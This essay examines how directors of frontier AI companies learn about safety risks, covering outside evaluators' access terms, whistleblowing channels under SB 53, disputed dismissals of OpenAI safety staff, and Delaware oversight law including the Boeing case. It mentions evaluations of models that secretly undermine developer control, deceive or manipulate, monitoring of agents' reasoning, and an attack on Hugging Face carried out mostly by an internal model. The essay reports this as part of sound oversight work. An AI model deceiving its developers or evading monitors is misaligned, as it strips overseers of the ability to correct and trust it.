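In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

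Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between what it understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

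Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow limits, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. According to METR's November assessment, Anthropic had a broader right in that project to redact any non-public information. That right may have applied only to that assessment, but a director would want to know which rule applies to the next one.

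UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Such sharing may help evaluators more than any list of documents, because they can only request documents they know about.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is alone in the highest of three tiers of access the company is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier receive less information, investigate narrow questions, and need permission to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

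### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It offered each of them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

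Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI staff use models internally, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

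UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on Apollo's access, which covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavorable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

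Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on evaluations, internal use and detection. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms for these reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

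Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored an alert. Under this rule, OpenAI can keep the engineer's statement out of the report unless Apollo finds other proof, perhaps in records that only OpenAI holds. It is reasonable to ask for confirmation, since Sutskever's memo showed how weak a case can be when it relies on what one colleague said. But Apollo's right to announce that OpenAI declined to attest to something then matters a great deal, because without the announcement readers would see no mention of the subject and have no reason to be suspicious.

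Transluce has a narrower task: assessing how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site, starting in early December. They will use a few models, at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read selected evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

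METR will begin its work at OpenAI by examining misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make the models safer, but it gives directors little they can use to check what executives tell them.

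| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's alignment evaluations | The largest reinforcement learning run; monitors, provisionally | Model internals during training |
| People and duration | Six people; no end date reported | Six people, four months | Six weeks; number of people not given | Not reported | Not reported |
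| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees OpenAI selects | Not specified | Not reported | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Internal messages | Not specified | No access to Slack, according to a critic | Same | Same | Same |
| Payment | Not reported | Not reported | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Not reported | Not reported |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | One report; OpenAI can redact, and results on internal-only models stay private | Not reported | Some findings |
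| Known route to directors | None | None | Unredacted findings go to the SSC | None | None |

These agreements still improve on OpenAI's older ones. Under the sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, and both their results and the contract terms were confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now tell the public about the conditions they work under, including requests that OpenAI refuses.

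### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Many safety researchers said it did not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company dismissed him, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

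Korbak is in a dispute with his former employer, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones, another critic, is suing OpenAI. Transluce has no such dispute, and it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a process for getting statements from the company about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

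This is a fair defence of starting with pilots. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the terms may improve. But Altman promised a level of access, and a month earlier Anthropic had let METR work much more like an employee despite the lack of industry standards. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI tied its announcement to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short.

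The restriction on interviews may do more harm than the missing documents. Suppose 100 people work on a training run and five of them know about a problem. An evaluator who interviews ten people chosen at random has a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five. With 50 interviews the chance is 97%. If the company selects the ten, the evaluator can't know the chance. It could be higher than 42%, because the company may choose the people who know most, or it could be zero, because the company may leave out all five.

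### Which findings go to the directors?

Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, its complete and unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Transluce can also take disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions to OpenAI's executives and the SSC. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the SSC directly. The SSC can therefore learn of a finding without relying on the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive to pass it on.

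The SSC will also receive results about internal-only models, which Transluce cannot publish. It may be the only body outside management to see them. These could be the most important results in the report, because an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Transluce's announcement does not specify who will deliver the report to the committee or when. OpenAI receives the report before publication so it can request redactions, and the committee might get its copy weeks later. If executives wanted to launch a model in the meantime, the directors would have no guarantee of seeing interim findings. The committee could ask Transluce to send the same version to it and management on the same day, and then meet the evaluators without executives present. It would also need someone to read the report closely.

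No comparable route is publicly known for Apollo, Goodfire or METR at OpenAI, or for METR at Anthropic. Press accounts of METR's terms at Anthropic mention neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects some of the directors, but they don't rule out private briefings. Directors can read whatever METR publishes without an executive choosing which parts they see. But the published version of the November assessment lacked most of the best evidence.

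Anthropic said it removed the evidence because it could help other developers. That reason doesn't apply to its directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so they could ask METR for the full text. Whether they have done so is not public.

A finding may change nothing even if it reaches the board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. A board could require executives to answer each serious finding in writing before it approves a release. The board would then have a record of what the evaluators found and why the company went ahead.

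### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, it isn't independent, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the independence rules for financial auditors.

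Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but METR lacks the examiners' authority, because it is there at Anthropic's invitation and a bank can't send examiners away for findings it dislikes.

Refusing payment solves only part of this problem. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, but it hopes to do a larger assessment next year, and OpenAI decides whether that happens. An evaluator whose reputation rests on access to frontier models could fear losing that access as much as a fee. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest. Goodfire could have faced a different one. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that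 OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in favour of its independence.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Suppose five equally competent evaluators would each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time, independently of one another. If the board picks one at random, the chance of missing the flaw is 30%. If executives could predict which of the five would miss it, and picked one of those whenever they could, the chance would be

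1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Executives cannot predict this as well, but after a few published reviews they will know which evaluators are strict. There is little sign so far that companies are choosing lenient ones. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes OpenAI, said it had chosen four good evaluators, and METR has published findings that embarrassed both companies. The temptation to avoid strict evaluators will be greater when a strict review could stop a valuable launch. A committee of directors could reduce it by choosing the evaluators itself and requiring management to get its consent before ending their access.

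## Can employees speak to directors directly?

Employees may know about problems that an outside evaluator would not think to ask about, but their concerns usually pass through other people before they reach a director. At OpenAI, staff can report a safety concern anonymously, and the compliance team decides whether to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to share some reports of this kind with their directors every quarter. In October 2026, three safety researchers wrote directly to the SSC just after OpenAI dismissed them.

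### The possible routes

Employees ordinarily raise concerns with a manager. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) recommends this for most safety concerns because judging them takes a lot of context. A manager who knows the model may be able to fix the problem the same day. But directors hear about it only if every manager in the chain passes it on, and by then they may have cut the engineer's explanation to one line in a report.

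An anonymous channel lets employees report things they wouldn't report under their own names, for example that a manager told staff not to repeat a failed test. OpenAI's channel is called the Integrity Line, and the people who run it can ask follow-up questions without learning who made the report. Anonymity is weaker when few people know the fact being reported. If only three people saw a test result, their manager can probably guess which of them reported it.

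An employee who writes to a named director or committee gives up anonymity but can have a conversation with them. A risk report gives management's conclusion, but a director who talks to the evaluator can also find out how close the decision was, who disagreed, and what evidence would change their minds.

Directors could also meet safety staff regularly without executives present. These meetings can bring out worries too vague for a complaint, such as a sense that a new model behaves oddly in a way no test measures. Regular meetings also protect the people who attend, because executives can't work out who complained when a director meets ten researchers every month, but they can if the director meets a researcher only when something is wrong.

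When other routes fail, employees can publish an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) covered a letter asking for protection for AI whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Directors can learn from such a letter how many people share a concern, which a risk report is unlikely to reveal. But the signatories can't include confidential evidence, and rivals and journalists read the letter at the same time as the directors.

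### What California's law guarantees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report that their company has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

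The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

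A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Directors are not on the list, though a director may count as someone with authority over the employee. An employee might want a lawyer's opinion before relying on that.

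Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a way to report these dangers anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It doesn't have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

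The quarterly rule matters because management no longer chooses whether directors hear about a report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats the rule as the most important feature of the anonymous channel, since directors can also use it to check how well the channel works. At OpenAI, the rule presumably covers the commercial company's directors, whereas the SSC belongs to the nonprofit. The reports should still reach the SSC, because the two boards overlap and the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, has a right to the safety information that the commercial board receives.

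But a quarter is a long time in AI development. OpenAI's on-call staff let a cyber evaluation continue after an alert on June 27, 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If one of them had used the anonymous channel that day, OpenAI could have waited until the end of September to tell its directors.

The Institute for Law & AI points out several other weaknesses in SB 53. "Covered employee" could mean a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team. Contractors have no protection, although companies often use them to attack models in search of flaws. The law does not explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations, though the employee can also sue.

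An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation case. A researcher who has a few strange transcripts but can't tell how dangerous the model is could properly file a report, yet have no claim under SB 53 if a manager identified the researcher and retaliated.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's policy covers much more than SB 53 does. Anyone who works for the company can raise any good-faith concern that its technology might cause harm, including gaps in testing or a breach of the Preparedness Framework. The compliance team reviews the concern with subject experts. The team can conclude that the right people are already dealing with the concern, or send it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the SSC "as appropriate".

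The stated goal of this review is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. But if the compliance team decides that the executives had enough information, the policy does not require anyone to tell the SSC that an employee disagreed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomed the team's central role because it had worried about conflicts of interest in OpenAI's legal department. It also noted that the policy leaves unclear whether the experts come from inside or outside the company.

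The table compares OpenAI's two procedures with the minimum under SB 53.

| | Misconduct report at OpenAI | Safety concern at OpenAI | Anonymous report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Anyone working for OpenAI | Anyone working for OpenAI | Covered employees |
| First reply | Within two business days, as a goal | No deadline | No deadline |
| Later updates | Within 30 days, in normal circumstances | When the review ends | Every month |
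| When directors hear | The Audit Committee may hear, if the allegation is serious | The SSC hears if the compliance team thinks it appropriate | At least once a quarter |

At OpenAI, an employee who reports a colleague's false expense claim gets firmer deadlines than one who reports a dangerous model. If a safety concern also falls under SB 53, the law requires OpenAI to provide monthly updates and quarterly reports, but the company's policy doesn't mention either. Employees who read only the policy would not know that the directors must be told about their report.

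The main text of the 2026 version also omits a safeguard from OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* (2024), which prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. OpenAI instead says that it will respect requests for anonymity and that it cannot access data that would identify the person.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, although it had described three channels for safety concerns. Anthropic published a policy the next month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is following the framework but considers the framework too weak would have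 to raise that concern another way.

Google DeepMind seems not to have published a whistleblowing policy by the time Anthropic did. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written shortly before Anthropic's policy came out, describes Anthropic as about to become only the second major AI company to publish one, after OpenAI. Google DeepMind's employees are also further removed from directors, because the board above them is that of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which oversees many businesses besides AI.

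### The October 2026 dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. On October 8 the three published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI.

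Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

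Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC that Balesni did this work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They added that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

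Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information for a press article about OpenAI's Astra model. They mentioned a rumour inside the company about "a shared board-level memo". They said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they had not been able to respond.

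OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decisions were not about safety concerns, and that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not disclose its specific reasons.

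Employers often keep such details private, and the letter gives only one side. But without them, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true. An employee may have broken a rule that managers might have overlooked in someone less critical.

Under SB 53, if an employee proves that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule probably wouldn't help someone dismissed only for talking to METR, because METR is not on the law's list of protected recipients. It might help someone dismissed partly for warning a manager.

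The SSC can look into Balesni's claim without waiting for a court. The claim is about conversations with board members, so the directors can start by asking one another whether those conversations took place. If they did, the next question is whether the board members knew what he was sharing outside the company, since they could have supported the project without approving every document.

The SSC could hire a lawyer who does no other work for OpenAI and have them read the investigation file. The lawyer should find out who started the investigation and when, and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. Retaliation would be a more likely explanation if those employees had kept their jobs.

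The SSC has not responded in public, as far as the news coverage shows, and OpenAI has not published its investigation. The researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. In its October 9 statement, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, but it did not name METR. In November it announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR.

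OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, after removing what he considered confidential. thezvi writes that the human resources department admitted the dismissal was retaliation for whistleblowing, and that the department believed OpenAI was in a hostile relationship with its own board and hid critical information from the board. thezvi had seen no denial of these claims. Employees who know about both cases may decide not to risk speaking to directors, though two similar cases don't prove that OpenAI uses its secrecy rules to remove critics.

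### Protecting secrets without stopping bad news

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists mishandling restricted data and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The company needs rules like these to keep its training methods from rivals and dangerous test results from people who would misuse them.

OpenAI says in a post about the policy that it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. The distinction is hard to apply when the evidence for a concern is a trade secret. For example, a researcher who thinks a new training method makes a model harder to monitor can't explain why without describing the method.

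Employees also need to know the rules in advance. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, an employee who had to keep METR informed could not be sure which messages were acceptable. Clearer rules would also have let OpenAI name the rule each person broke without revealing what they had shared.

Contracts can also silence people. In August 2024, US senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman about a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who accused the company of using "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements. Grassley (2024) was concerned that these agreements might stop employees from going to regulators. SB 53 now bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

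Secrecy and openness conflict much less when an employee speaks to a director, who already has a duty to keep the company's secrets. A board could adopt a rule that any employee may send the SSC any safety-relevant document through a secure system, and that doing so never breaches confidentiality. The most hazardous material could go only to an expert director. More people would then know the company's secrets, and directors would sometimes hear only one side of a story, so they would need to check it with others before acting. That still seems better than leaving employees to choose between a manager who may not pass on a warning and an outsider they may not be allowed to tell.

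### Do internal reports prevent harm?

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary corporate hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied hotline records from US public companies and found that companies whose employees filed more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and pay less in settlements. This suggests many reports can be a sign of a healthy company. But a well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The study also can't show whether hotlines catch rare technical failures in AI models.

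A board should also be careful about what it infers from silence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that five employees would know about it if it did. If each would report it 40% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. After hearing nothing, directors should think there is only about a 2% chance of a problem:

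0.2 × 0.6⁵ / (0.2 × 0.6⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 2%.

Suppose a colleague's dismissal frightens people, and each now has only a 10% chance of reporting the problem. The chance that all five stay silent rises to 59%, and the chance that there is a problem when directors hear nothing rises to about 13%. In both cases, the directors receive no reports. They could get some idea of which case they are in by anonymously asking staff whether they would report a serious problem, and asking again after events like the October dismissals.

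Governments can influence how willing people are to report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* cites research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. It adds that the California attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will not include reports that stay inside a company, so only the company's officers and directors will know how many of those there are.

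## What does the law require directors to find out?

A director's general duty to find things out comes from company law. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts require directors to try, in good faith, to set up a reporting system and to act on the warnings it produces. The courts do not require a second source of information, and they protect directors who trust an official source they have no reason to doubt. The newer AI laws mostly require companies to give information to regulators and the public, though SB 53's whistleblower rule also makes large AI companies show their directors some employee reports.

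### The duty to set up a reporting system

In 1963, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. In the 1996 *Caremark* decision, the judge, Chancellor William Allen, went further and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has a reporting system. He was approving the settlement of a lawsuit by stockholders of Caremark, a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors to refer patients.

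Later courts turned this into a two-part test. Directors may be liable if they never set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Stockholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Stockholders seldom win. Cooley PubCo (2019) quotes the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The stockholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, and most company charters free directors from paying damages for it.

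The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gives an example of the first kind of failure. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had seen positive tests for listeria since 2013. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the lower court dismissed the case because it thought the stockholder was complaining about how well the company's controls worked, not whether they existed. The Supreme Court disagreed because Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety, and managers had no instructions to report on it.

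The court let directors design a system that suits their business, but said they "must make a good faith effort — i.e., try" (quoted in Skadden, 2019). Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations. The court answered that a company can pass its inspections while its directors monitor nothing, a point that Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* treats as central.

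### Officers have to report upwards

A reporting system won't work if the executives at the top of it keep quiet. Until January 2023, Delaware's courts had expressly applied the oversight duty only to directors. That month, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) applied it to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. In that case, stockholders accused McDonald's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself.

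Under this ruling, officers must gather information about their own area and either deal with red flags or report them upwards. Red flags include anything the board would want to know. Officers usually answer only for their own area, but one who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it just because it falls outside that area. Like directors, officers are liable only if they act in bad faith.

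The rule applies to the people in an AI company who are most likely to keep a warning from reaching the board. Suppose a head of safety systems learns that staff have switched off a monitor that the safety framework requires, and hides this from the directors so that a launch can go ahead. Stockholders would have a case against the executive, but probably not against the directors, who could rely on the executive in good faith if they had no reason to suspect anything. The case against the executive would be much weaker if the executive honestly thought the problem was minor, which is probably the more common reason for not reporting one.

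The directors of McDonald's fared better in court than its head of human resources. Goodwin (2023) reports that the same judge dismissed the claims against them in March 2023. They had responded to the warnings they received, and even a late or weak response is hard to call bad faith.

### Why one official channel is comfortable

Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on outside experts, if the expert was chosen with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. An executive may choose the expert, because the statute covers experts selected "by or on behalf of the corporation".

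Part-time directors need some rule like this to do their job. Few people would join the board of an AI company if they had to rerun its biology evaluations themselves to avoid being sued. But the rule also affects how much directors want to know, as the table shows.

| What the directors have | What they do | Likely position in Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| No board-level reporting on a central safety risk | Nothing | Exposed, as in *Marchand* |
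| One official report, and no reason to doubt it | Rely on it | Protected |
| An official report, and a second source that contradicts it | Look into the conflict and decide in good faith | Protected, even if they decide wrongly |
| An official report, and a second source that contradicts it | Ignore the second source | Exposed |

Directors who receive one official report showing no problems are already legally protected. Adding an outside evaluator or a direct line for employees gives them no more protection, and if they hear a warning that way, they have to act on it. A cautious lawyer might even advise them to keep safety researchers' complaints out of the board papers, because directors can't have ignored a complaint they never saw.

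Directors would be short-sighted to avoid information about possible problems. They have good protection if they investigate a warning, but may lose the defence of good faith if they avoid information on purpose. They also can't control every source. A newspaper can publish a red flag, which is roughly what happened to Boeing.

### What Boeing's directors did not have

Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone aboard. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that was prone to false readings, and most pilots did not know the program existed. Stockholders obtained about 44,100 documents from Boeing and used them to sue its directors. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) sets out their allegations.

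Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The Audit Committee handled risk in general, but it concentrated on financial risk and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of the plane's development and its grounding. Three people who were there when the board approved the plane in 2011 said no director asked how larger engines would affect its safety. A director who retired that year had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

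Boeing staff could take safety problems to the Safety Review Board, which ranked below the most senior executives and had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing airplane. Some complaints like his reached senior management, but none reached the directors.

After the first crash, the directors' main source of information was the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. He first wrote to them a week later, told them the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from pilots, a director forwarded him a summary of the news. Muilenburg told the board that the article was "categorically false". The directors then held an optional call with no minutes. At their two-day meeting in December, they set aside five minutes for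 a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February they decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs.

Meanwhile the US aviation regulator had estimated that, without a fix, the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing's own analysis agreed, and nobody briefed the directors on the risk. If crashes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next four months was between

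1 − e^(−1/9) ≈ 11% and 1 − e^(−1/6) ≈ 15%.

If the directors had seen these figures, they might still have kept the airplane flying, but they would have known how large a risk they were taking. The second crash came about two weeks after the directors postponed the investigation.

In April 2019 the board spent over two hours on the 737 MAX and created a committee to look into it. The vice presidents in charge of engineering and safety for commercial airplanes spoke to the directors for the first time. Muilenburg later began getting weekly reports of safety issues from engineers' meetings. He eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet after the first crash.

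### What the court inferred, and why it was not a verdict

Boeing's directors asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. Zurn let the main claim against the directors proceed on both parts of the *Caremark* test. She found it reasonable to infer that the board had no reporting system for safety, and that it had treated the first crash, which was a red flag, as a public relations problem.

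One of her inferences bears directly on boards that depend on executives. The directors argued that management had kept them informed, but Muilenburg had decided when to send his updates and what to put in them. She held that, for a risk as central as airplane safety, reports at management's discretion were not enough to show that the board had a system.

She also counted it against the directors that managers knew about defects and complaints that never reached the board. She took this as evidence that the board had failed to set up a way to receive such information. A board's ignorance can therefore count against it if it never asked to be informed.

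The plaintiffs still needed a sign of bad faith. One came from an email that a director, Arthur Collins, wrote after the second crash. He proposed a whole meeting on quality and recalled that Medtronic's board used to begin every meeting with product safety. Zurn took this to show that the directors knew what they should have been doing. That seems a little harsh on Collins, who was trying to fix the problem. Directors who hear about the case may hesitate to write down what they learn from an accident.

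The court decided only that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, not that they were liable. That allowed the stockholders to pursue the claim in Boeing's name and gather more evidence. The directors had not put on a defence at that stage. The two sides settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so the allegations never went to trial. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns.

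For many lawyers, the lesson was to keep better records. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) thought that, for litigation, the reminder to document the board's safety work might be even more important than the reminder to do it. Stockholders can demand a company's records before they sue, and the court inferred that if evidence helpful to the directors was missing from Boeing's documents, it did not exist. Minutes of a safety discussion are useful, but a board can produce good minutes of a meeting at which it learned nothing. Delaware has since limited stockholders mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so a plaintiff might never see an email like Collins's.

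### Would this apply to an AI company?

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the Boeing decision in a series of Delaware cases about directors' oversight of product safety. A stockholder suing the directors of a frontier AI company would argue that safe models are as central to the company's business as safe airplanes are to Boeing's. The argument is plausible, particularly if the company tells investors and the public how dangerous its models could become.

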